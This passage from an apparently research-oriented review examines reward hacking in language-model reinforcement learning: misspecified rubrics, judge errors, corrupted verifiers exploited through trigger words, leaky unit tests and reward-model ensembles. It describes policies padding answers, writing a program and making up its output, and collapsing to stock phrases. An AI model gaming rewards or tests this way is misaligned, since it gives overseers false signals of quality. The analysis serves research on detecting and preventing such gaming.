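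Training time mattered as well as size. In the Atari game, longer training on a proxy that underpenalized jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the summary of the nine proxies lists that one as harmless. A good correlation between proxy and true reward did not prevent hacking either. Pan and colleagues computed it over 30 runs of each policy, and it was usually still clearly positive for policies that were hacking the proxy.

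The experiment shows that misspecification alone can make quality fall while the score rises, including the sudden falls that normally distributed noise can't explain. It doesn't measure how often designers make such mistakes, because Pan and colleagues introduced them deliberately. They also had to decide which reward was the true one. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure even though many patients would consider the proxy the better goal.

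### Telling the judge's errors from the rubric's

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to current practice. In this kind of training, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A criterion might be that the response lists at least three symptoms of a disease. A language model judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria marked as met. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

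Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which was not used in training, then applied the same rubrics to the same responses. On medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of criteria and the strong judge on 92 percent.

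One measure of the judge's errors during training is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. A criterion is newly credited if the judge credited it at one checkpoint but not 25 steps earlier. In the medical run, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak judge but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong judge. Larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise under the weak judge.

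A little of that rise may be an artefact, because once a policy stops improving, more of the new credits come from borderline verdicts that happen to flip between checkpoints. But the weak judge's total reward kept climbing while the panel's stood still, which flips alone would not cause. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the same policy peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

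This is hard to reconcile with the idea that judge errors only slow learning. By the panel's majority vote, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3 percent of all medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8 percent. If about a quarter of the criteria were really met at the start, as the panel's scores suggest, J was roughly 0.6. Random errors start to do lasting harm when J falls to zero, so these errors were evidently not random. Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause and found three similarly common patterns. The judge credited a compound criterion when only part of it was met, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, though the weak one made about seven times as many errors. Nobody tested whether averaging repeated judgments from the weak judge would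 have removed its errors, but errors this regular look like misspecification in the judge.

The panel can be wrong too. The strong judge matched about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, given on other prompts, about as well as the panel members did. So the 15 to 21 percent of its credits that the panel rejected may include as many mistakes by the panel as by the judge. The weak judge's agreement with the experts was about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale.

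### The same judges with and without the rubric

The second comparison uses the medical run with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel pairs of answers to 500 prompts, one from the trained model and one from its base model. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. When it judged without the rubric, it preferred the base model on 78.4 percent. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie, the panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubric and the base model when it didn't.

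In ratings given without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell from 4.91 to 3.89. Answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

A plausible reason is that the rubrics put about 90 percent of their weight on things a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and under 9 percent on errors or other things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer about anaemia is much easier than listing every way the answer could be misleading or long-winded. During training, the share of "contain" criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of "avoid" criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Longer answers also contained more false claims, mostly because they contained more claims overall. For a given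 prompt, how much of the rubric an answer met was almost unrelated to the proportion of its claims that were false.

This contrast comes close to isolating target error because the judges and the responses are the same in both conditions and only the standard changes. The training judge's mistakes can't explain the 85.8 percent, because the panel applied the rubric in that comparison. Sampling error in a learned reward model can't explain it either, because no such model was involved. The remaining explanation is that the rubric's criteria differ from what the judges consider a good answer, so a better judge of the same rubric would still score the worse answers higher.

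The comparison shows that rubric scores don't reflect the decline, even when the rubric is applied well. It doesn't show that the rubric alone made the answers worse, because the strong judge also made some errors during training, and the policy may have learned some of its padding by exploiting them. Finding the cause would require changing the rubric and training again.

The argument works only if the verdicts without a rubric are close to the intended reward and the panel makes no large mistakes that depend on seeing the rubric. Both are assumptions, because no human took part in this comparison.

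### Are the rubric-free judges right?

The "rubric-free" judges did not see the criteria for the particular prompt, but they did get general instructions. They had to rate completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall score. They also had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. The trained model produced long lists with more mistakes, so the instructions penalized what training had increased. Different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal.

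On the other hand, the judges here chose the shorter answers, even though language models used as judges tend to favour long ones, a known bias listed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026). All three panel members, asked separately, preferred the base model on 68 to 73 percent of prompts. They could still share a bias, as models trained on similar data often do.

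The reversal was also weaker elsewhere. The table shows all four runs. Its quality ratings come from a separate comparison, so the medical figure for the strong judge differs slightly from the one above.

| Domain and training judge | New credits rejected by the panel | Change in overall quality without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 39% rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong | 15–21%, no trend | −0.95 |
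| Science, weak | 63% rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, strong | 19–28%, no trend | −0.31 |

In science, the trained model still won only 37.6 percent of comparisons with the strong judge, but this was much closer to parity than with the weak judge. Switching from the weak judge to the strong one removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four-fifths of it in science. If these single runs are typical, judge error caused more of the decline than rubric error in both domains. This is evidence against blaming mainly the rubric, but weaker evidence against the misspecification view as a whole, because the judges' errors were so regular.

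Results on HealthBench were also mixed. Without a rubric, the panel's majority preferred the base model on 57 percent of the decided prompts, and overall quality fell by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's rubrics, which put more weight on things to avoid. But the rubrics can't explain the smaller fall in quality, because the policy never trained on them and the judges in this comparison didn't see them. A more likely reason is that answers to HealthBench's questions grew less, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 2.8.

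### A second study and a different culprit

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeats the medical experiment with another model, Qwen3-4B, and adds a standard that doesn't depend on a judge's overall impression. HealthBench has detailed criteria for each question and a smaller set that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Rubric training raised the score on the detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered the score on the agreed ones from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text. A language model did the grading here too, but it matched individual physicians nearly as well as they matched one another.

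The same study gives the best reason to distrust rubric-free judges. In medicine, its two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, both preferred the untrained model, in 66 and 94 percent of the pairs they decided, so the reversal there is fairly solid. In science, the result depends on the judge, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1 percent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90 percent. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model, so rubric training does not make answers worse everywhere.

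*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also disputes the diagnosis. Mahmoud and colleagues blamed criteria missing from the rubrics, but this later study attributes the divergence to adding the criteria up, which lets a policy make up for missing the one decision that matters by collecting easy points elsewhere. The test of this explanation kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the verdicts became a reward. When a group of criteria counted only if the answer met all of them, the score on the physicians' agreed criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall score, it rose to 36.7. Making answers 42 percent shorter raised the score only to 27.1.

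In medicine, these changes recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, so the way scores are summed causes part of it, and missing criteria may well account for some of the rest. In science, changing the aggregation without rewriting the criteria recovered little. In the terms of Pan and colleagues, a sum that lets hydration advice offset a missed emergency is misweighted, and a rubric with no criterion for padding has the wrong ontology. Both are errors in the target, so a more accurate judge applying the same sum to the same criteria would correct neither.

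## The view that what matters is whether an error can be exploited

Some researchers care less about where an error comes from than about whether the policy can exploit it. An exploitable error is a wrongly granted reward that depends on a feature the policy can learn to produce, such as a word or a format. If there is no such feature, or the policy never produces it, the error should do little more than slow training.

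Whether an error can be exploited is a separate question from whether it is noise or misspecification. A verifier that always rejects correct answers in a certain format is misspecified, but the policy gains nothing from that error and can learn to use another format. The noise in a frozen reward model is exploitable if the policy can learn its pattern.

### A corrupted arithmetic verifier

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They chose sums that a program can check exactly, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and corrupted the verifier in controlled ways. Some errors flipped the verdict at random, while others were systematic, meaning that they depended on some feature of the question or the response. With each corrupted verifier, they trained two base models (models without instruction tuning), Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps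 using a close variant of GRPO.

The table shows the percentage of new sums that the trained models solved in one attempt. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6 percent and OLMo 16.2 percent.

| What the verifier got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepted a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejected a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
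| Rejected correct answers that used a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10 percent of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepted any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepted any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the analysis of J predicts, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind at the end of one of these runs. Systematic rejections did little damage, even when the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which initially included nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

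Systematic acceptances had much worse effects. With the near-miss rule, the policy learned to get close to the true value, and by about step 50 almost every response earned the full reward. Accuracy stopped rising because rewards within a group hardly differed. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side of the true value. The verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided rule rewards consistent over- or underestimation.

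The ordering held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the errors were artificial, and most occurred every time their condition was met.

### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

Under both word rules, the word earns full reward for any answer, but the models wrote different things along with each word. After "Certainly!", they wrote ordinary step-by-step arithmetic that was usually correct. With "python", they wrote a short program and then made up its output, because they couldn't run it.

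Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a feature t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain t

Here A*(y) is the advantage that response y would have under the exact verifier. Suppose one response in a group of four is correct. Its advantage is 1.73, and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. C is 0.58 if the feature appears in the correct response and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in two wrong ones. A positive C means the feature tends to accompany correct answers.

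To see whether this number predicts the outcome, they used three-word phrases as triggers, training a separate OLMo model for each phrase. They took phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the untrained model's responses, and included all 30 suitable ones with a positive conditional advantage and about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. Four cases illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
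|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

Rewarding a common phrase that accompanies wrong answers leads to collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt and never answering. A rarer phrase of this kind tends to disappear, because training favours correct answers and most of those don't contain it. Phrases that accompany correct answers become more common as those answers do, until every response earns full reward and accuracy levels off.

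Both conditional advantage and starting frequency are therefore needed, but not as a simple product. Gupta and Joshi describe the loss as following that product, which is lowest for "reason step by", slightly below zero for "let me verify", slightly above zero for "add the first", and highest for "to the result". Final accuracy does not follow this order.

The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the policies stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. A plausible reason is that a correct answer always earns a reward of 1, so trying to answer correctly becomes the better option once the policy succeeds often enough.

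Computing the conditional advantage requires correct verdicts. A developer with an exact verifier would not need the flawed one, so in practice developers would have to estimate the conditional advantage from a small set of carefully checked responses.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Persistent false positives don't always cause this much damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares two sets of unit tests for the same 250 short Python tasks. The original set has about three tests per task and lets some wrong programs through. The "hardened" set has about 105 per task. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on each set, with five random seeds. The main analysis and the threshold for a harmful effect were preregistered.

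The models trained on leaky tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the models trained on hardened tests. On 292 held-out tasks, all scored with the larger kind of test set, they scored only 0.20 points lower. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point threshold.

The bound offers limited reassurance, because a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain in held-out accuracy from training, which was only about 2 points. The leak was also smaller than the reward gap suggests. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests found that only 48 percent were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or disputable conventions.

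The tests sometimes rewarded wrong code. In about 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all of the positive signal went to wrong programs. If the policy were learning to exploit the tests, wrong programs should have made up a growing share of the rewarded ones. Their share was 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, which is not a detectable rise.

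Other evidence also suggests that training selected mistakes the models already made. Untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs, and for 9 of 11 recurring errors, these outputs were at least as common among the untrained models' accepted mistakes as among the trained models'. The policy also did not settle on one trick. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

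The contrast with the arithmetic experiment probably comes from how widely each error applies. The word "python" earned a reward on every problem, so practice on one problem helped with the next. A gap in one task's tests rewards particular wrong programs for that task, and learning to write them brings little reward on other tasks. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

The results also cover only short tasks and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. When the experiment was repeated with two other model families, the rates of wrongly rewarded code were similar, and new 800-step runs showed no growth in exploitation. The DeepSeek-Coder runs were sensitive enough to count as evidence against growth, but the Llama runs would have missed a four-point rise about 63 percent of the time. The results don't show what a much more capable model would do with the same tests over a longer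 run.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

The view becomes circular if we call an error exploitable only after a policy has exploited it, because no result could then count against the view. To test it, we need to use it to predict exploitation before training starts.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to do this for language models that judge mathematics answers against a reference. These judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, they multiplied how often the untrained policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. They call the result exposure and express it as the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per training step. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time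 has an exposure of about 6.

Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost never produced these patterns naturally (19 of 174,760 responses), and it exploited none of them in three training runs without intervention. So the team first fine-tuned the policy on data containing the patterns at different rates. After this preparation, the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 33 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

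In six further runs, the researchers planted two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors alone gave different predictions. Exposure predicted the right pattern every time. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9 percent accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3 percent accuracy was exploited in only one.

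Exposure's advantage over simpler measures is smaller when predicting whether a policy exploits a pattern at all. A randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one 97.4 percent of the time, but the corresponding figure for the judge's acceptance rate alone was 93.7 percent. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where most honest attempts fail and an accepted piece of nonsense stands out from its group.

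Wang and colleagues studied subtler errors by adding a bonus to a judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. Their policy exploited six of the eight biases they tested, after 68 to 478 steps. Most of the biases it exploited late rewarded features that were less common in good responses early in training. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that features accompanying correct answers become more common as those answers do.

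### Evidence from 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that an error's structure determines the kind of outcome, and its rate determines how much harm it does. They say random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable false positives lead to plateaus or collapse. They add that the outcome also depends on whether the policy already tends to behave in ways that lead it to the error, and on whether training has enough steps and enough legitimate reward to recover from a delay.

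Their survey includes collapses with judges that nobody had deliberately corrupted. In one case, 94 percent of a policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

Errors that they class as unexploitable can still reduce accuracy. They cite an experiment by Zhu and Kang that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10 percent of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. No trigger earns a reward across questions in this experiment, but the verifier rewards mistakes that the policy already tends to make. Whether this counts as exploitation depends partly on how the term is defined, so the boundary between exploitable and unexploitable errors is less sharp than the summary suggests.

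The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results come from a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi therefore compare only the direction of effects, not their size. They also take the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so Egashira and colleagues' experiment can't independently support the scheme.

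The survey largely leaves out reward models learned from human preferences. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on these models. The usual accuracy measure counts every wrongly ranked pair of responses as equally bad. The paper's "harm-aware" version ignores a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training will generally make that response less likely anyway.

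They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the standard of quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help, although the exploitability view suggests it should. Exposure works well for a few known patterns, but nobody has shown that a similar measure works for the many small errors of a learned reward model.

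### The same error with a different policy

If exploitability depends on the policy, a verifier can't be safe or unsafe by itself. Egashira and colleagues found such a dependence when they repeated their experiment with an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The "python" rule, which had destroyed both base models, did no harm because this model never wrote the word. The near-miss rule, which had only stalled the base models, made the instruction-tuned model's accuracy collapse at most settings, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers and so had little incentive to improve.

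The policy also changes during training. Lyu and colleagues did four runs in which the judge accepted the lower-exposure pattern more often than the higher-exposure one. In three of them, the lower-exposure pattern displaced the other by step 300, even though its starting exposure was below the level at which any pattern spread in the main runs. The higher-exposure pattern had become so common that it no longer stood out within a group, while the pattern the judge accepted more reliably still did.

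In a simplified model of training, Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable responses barely affect the policy. But how improbable the responses must be depends on the length of training. The threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that has little effect in a short run may matter in a long one.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a two-part condition under which wrong responses become a larger share of accepted responses. The first part is never negative and increases with that share, so exploitation can reinforce itself. The second part depends on whether the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. It can be negative and cancel the first part, which would fit the flat share in the leaky-test runs. Both parts depend on the current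 policy, so the balance between them can shift.

They also prove that a record of responses and verdicts can't reveal exploitation by itself, because it would look the same if every accepted response were correct. A reader who knows the subject can still spot mistakes in the responses, but that knowledge comes from outside the record. A developer can also look for flaws before training. Ray (2026) found in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* that simple search discovered an exploit in a deliberately faulty mathematics verifier within two queries in 94 of 100 trials. The search drew its candidate answers from a fixed set of templates, so the result shows how easy a known kind of bug is to find, not how likely a policy is to reach it.

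Pan and colleagues found that stronger policies, in this case larger networks, exploited more errors in several of their simulated tasks. Coding agents provide some contrary evidence. *SpecBench* (2026) compares their scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap narrowed with capability but never closed. However, *SpecBench* evaluated finished models and did not train policies against the visible tests.

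Reinforcement learning may matter more than general capability in determining whether a model exploits flaws. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it given further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. This comparison covers only one pair of models on one benchmark, and the survey warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons.

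## Does disagreement between reward models reveal the cause?

Noise is, by definition, the part of a reward model's error that would change if developers retrained the model, so they can test for it without new human judgements. They can train several reward models in the same way but with different random seeds or labels, optimize the policy against one of them, and compare how all of them score the optimized policy's responses. If the other models score these responses much lower, the first model's high scores were partly noise. If every model scores them highly, the responses may be good, or the models may all be wrong in the same way.

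### Two models from two halves of the data

The simplest version needs only two reward models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized policies against one model and used the other, held-out model only to score the results. Each reward model has its own zero point, so before comparing scores, they subtracted from each model's scores its average on several thousand other samples.

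The two models gave the policy similar average scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the optimized model gave higher scores than the held-out one. The same split eventually appeared in every run.

The gap estimates how much noise in the optimized model's score the policy has selected for. The policy never trained against the held-out model, so that model's noise did not influence which responses the policy learned to give and should average out to zero on them. The optimized model's noise is positive on those responses because the policy selected for it. In the example of the two medicines, the proxy reward was 3.0 and the average over retrainings was 2.2, so a held-out model would give about 2.2 and the gap would be about 0.8. But the intended reward was 0.5, and the comparison would miss the other 1.7 points of error because they would be in both models' scores.

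Bai and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive because both models might fail in the same way, and they regarded human comparisons of the policy at different stages as the rigorous test. The set-up also affects the size of the gap. Each model learned from only half of the labels, which makes the noise larger than in a model trained on all of them. The runs limited responses to 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, so the policies had little chance to exploit a preference for long answers.

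They repeated the test with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest held-out model. The gap between the small and large models' scores is harder to interpret, because the models differ in what they can represent as well as in the labels they learned from, so some of the gap may be model-class error.

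### What disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what disagreement can show with any number of models. Suppose that J models score the same response, and that each model's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u. All these parts are independent and average zero. If we average the J scores, the individual parts partly cancel but the shared part remains:

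variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Now define disagreement as the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. Every score contains the same true quality and the same c, so both cancel when we subtract the mean. Only the individual parts are left, slightly reduced because the mean contains a little of each:

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

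The shared part does not appear in this formula. The table works through four cases with J = 4.

| Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 1.025 |

With Var(u) = 0.5, disagreement is 0.375 with or without shared error, but the error variance of the average is five times as large when Var(c) is 0.5 as when it is 0. In the bottom two rows, the four models that disagree widely have a more accurate average than the four that almost agree, so agreement is not a reliable sign of quality.

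Because of this variance, optimization selects overrated responses. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, best-of-n overrates the response it selects by at most √(2 × error variance × log n) on average, not counting any error shared by all responses to the prompt. For n = 16, this limit is 0.83 in the top row and 1.86 in the row below, even though the level of disagreement is the same in both.

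The formulas also show how much an ensemble, a group of models whose scores developers combine, can help. In the earlier best-of-100 example, selecting by the noisy score gave a true value of 1.77, and a perfect score would have given 2.51. If all of the error is individual, averaging four models gives 2.24, and adding more moves the value closer to 2.51. If half of the error variance is shared, averaging four models gives 1.97, and adding more cannot raise the value above 2.05.

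Disagreement can also be harmless. If one of two otherwise identical models adds 2 points to every response to a certain prompt, disagreement on that prompt is 1, but both models rank the responses identically and best-of-n picks the same response. Developers have to remove such offsets before interpreting disagreement. Subtracting each model's overall average isn't enough if the offsets vary from prompt to prompt.

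### Why the scores alone cannot identify shared error

No cleverer statistic would solve the problem, and Afrin and Shihab's proof of this is short. Each model's score r is the true quality q plus that model's error e. Take any function h of the response that averages zero over the candidate responses. If half of the candidates contain a bulleted list, h could be +1 for those and −1 for the rest. Now imagine a second world in which the true quality is q + h and every model's error is e − h. The scores in that world are

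(q + h) + (e − h) = q + e = r

So each model gives a response the same score whether lists make an answer better and the models are right to reward them, or lists are worthless and all the models share a bias towards them. Anything we calculate from the scores will also be the same, however many models we use. Moya and colleagues' result about verifiers holds for the same reason, since a record of verdicts would look the same if every accepted response had been correct.

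To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs either an anchor, which will have its own errors, or an assumption about what shared errors look like.

### Ensembles built on one pretrained model

The formulas don't determine how large the shared part is in practice. An early experiment suggested that it was large. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries was better. All members of an ensemble started from the same small language model, but each had a different random final layer and was trained on a different random half of the comparisons.

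To measure errors exactly, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on all of their human data and used its outputs as the labels for the ensembles. They then checked whether ensemble members disagreed most on the pairs that the ensemble got most wrong. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, and the higher figure accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in error. Even a perfect estimate of the noise would not give a correlation of 1, since a model with very uncertain predictions is sometimes right by luck. But the conditions were favourable because, as with a gold reward model, there was no target error for the ensemble to miss.

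In a separate test with human labels, they used the ensemble to choose which 4,096 comparisons to train on. Choosing the pairs with the most disagreement did not produce a better reward model than choosing at random. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

The members of many later ensembles have even more in common. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, lists several designs that train only small scoring layers or adapters on top of one pretrained model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses disagreement to choose preference data, the members are small networks that read the output of a single frozen language model. If that output is nearly the same for a correct dose and a wrong one, every member will have difficulty telling them apart. *RewardUQ* found that the size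 and starting point of the underlying model had the largest effect on the results. But it judged the uncertainty estimates against preference labels, so an ensemble could do well even if its members shared every error in the labels.

### When ensembles worked

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had much better results using ensembles as a remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on identical data from one pretrained model, changing only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. A larger gold reward model supplied the labels, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They left the labels clean in one condition and flipped 25 percent of them at random in another.

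They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the plain average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Under the lowest score, a response does well only if every model rates it highly. Under the variance penalty, with four models and a penalty weight of 0.5, a response with scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 drops from 3 to 1, while a response that every model scores at 3 stays at 3.

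In best-of-n with n as high as 12,500, the lowest score and the variance penalty led to no overoptimization, but the plain average did when a quarter of the labels were flipped. Ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with flipped ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated the rest. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality considerably.

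Disagreement also behaved as expected if it measures noise. It started much higher with flipped labels. When the policy optimized the plain average, disagreement almost tripled during training with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with flipped ones. Adding the variance penalty reduced the growth with flipped labels to about 20 percent. So the policy drifted towards responses on which the models disagreed, but less so when the objective penalized disagreement.

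The experiment's design explains much of this success. Because of the gold model, the reward models had no target error in common, and the added label errors were random. None of these rules would have corrected the score of a response that all five models overrated, since its lowest score would be high and the variance among its scores low.

### Flaws that survived new pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data and reached a more negative conclusion. Their reward models varied in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, so they could separate the disagreement due to each. They used one reward model to pick the best of several responses, then scored that response with the others. Models from the same pretraining run also overrated it, while models from other runs gave it clearly lower scores. This difference persisted in larger models. Reinforcement learning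 increased the disagreement further, especially between models from different pretraining runs and when the KL penalty was weak.

An ensemble whose members differ in pretraining seed should therefore work better than one whose members differ only in fine-tuning, and it did. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models' best-of-n picks beat the starting policy's summaries 90 percent of the time with the pretraining ensemble, 87.3 percent with the fine-tuning ensemble, and 85.3 percent with a single reward model. The judge was a bigger reward model trained on the same preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used a separate language model that had not been trained on these preferences, they saw more cases of strong optimization making the responses worse. This suggests that the bigger reward model shared some of the errors it was used to detect.

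They also looked for flaws that no ensemble prevented, and found them in all three tasks:

- A policy trained to be a helpful assistant wrote lists in about half of its answers, up from roughly 8 percent in the preference data. This happened with three of the five reward models individually and with their average.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and a measure of how much they copied from the original doubled too.
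- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

The models' agreement looked the same for lists and for long summaries, but the preference data suggest different causes, not all of them target error. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so there is little sign that the labellers wanted them. The models probably extrapolated badly to answers unlike those in their training data. Preferred summaries, however, were slightly longer than rejected ones, so the policy may have exaggerated a real tendency in the labels.

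### Shared error can still be noise

Agreement between reward models does not show that their error is misspecification, because models that learn from the same labels can share the same noise. Suppose five reward models learn from one batch of labels that happens to contain many well-liked bulleted lists. All five overrate lists, but this error is noise because a fresh batch of labels would correct it.

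What disagreement can detect therefore depends on what the experimenters changed between models.

| Experiment | What differed between the models | Noise that they could still share |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Labels, in separate halves | Pretraining |
| Gleave and Irving | Final layer, random half of the labels | Pretraining, some of the label noise |
| Coste and colleagues | Final layer, order of the data | Pretraining, most of the label noise |
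| Eisenstein and colleagues | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Most of the label noise |

None of these experiments changed both the labels and the pretraining. Each one probably underestimates the noise, though nobody knows by how much.

### Judges from different companies

A cheaper way to get varied models is to take them from different companies, which is common when language models act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine such models from seven families. The judges had to decide, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

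If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

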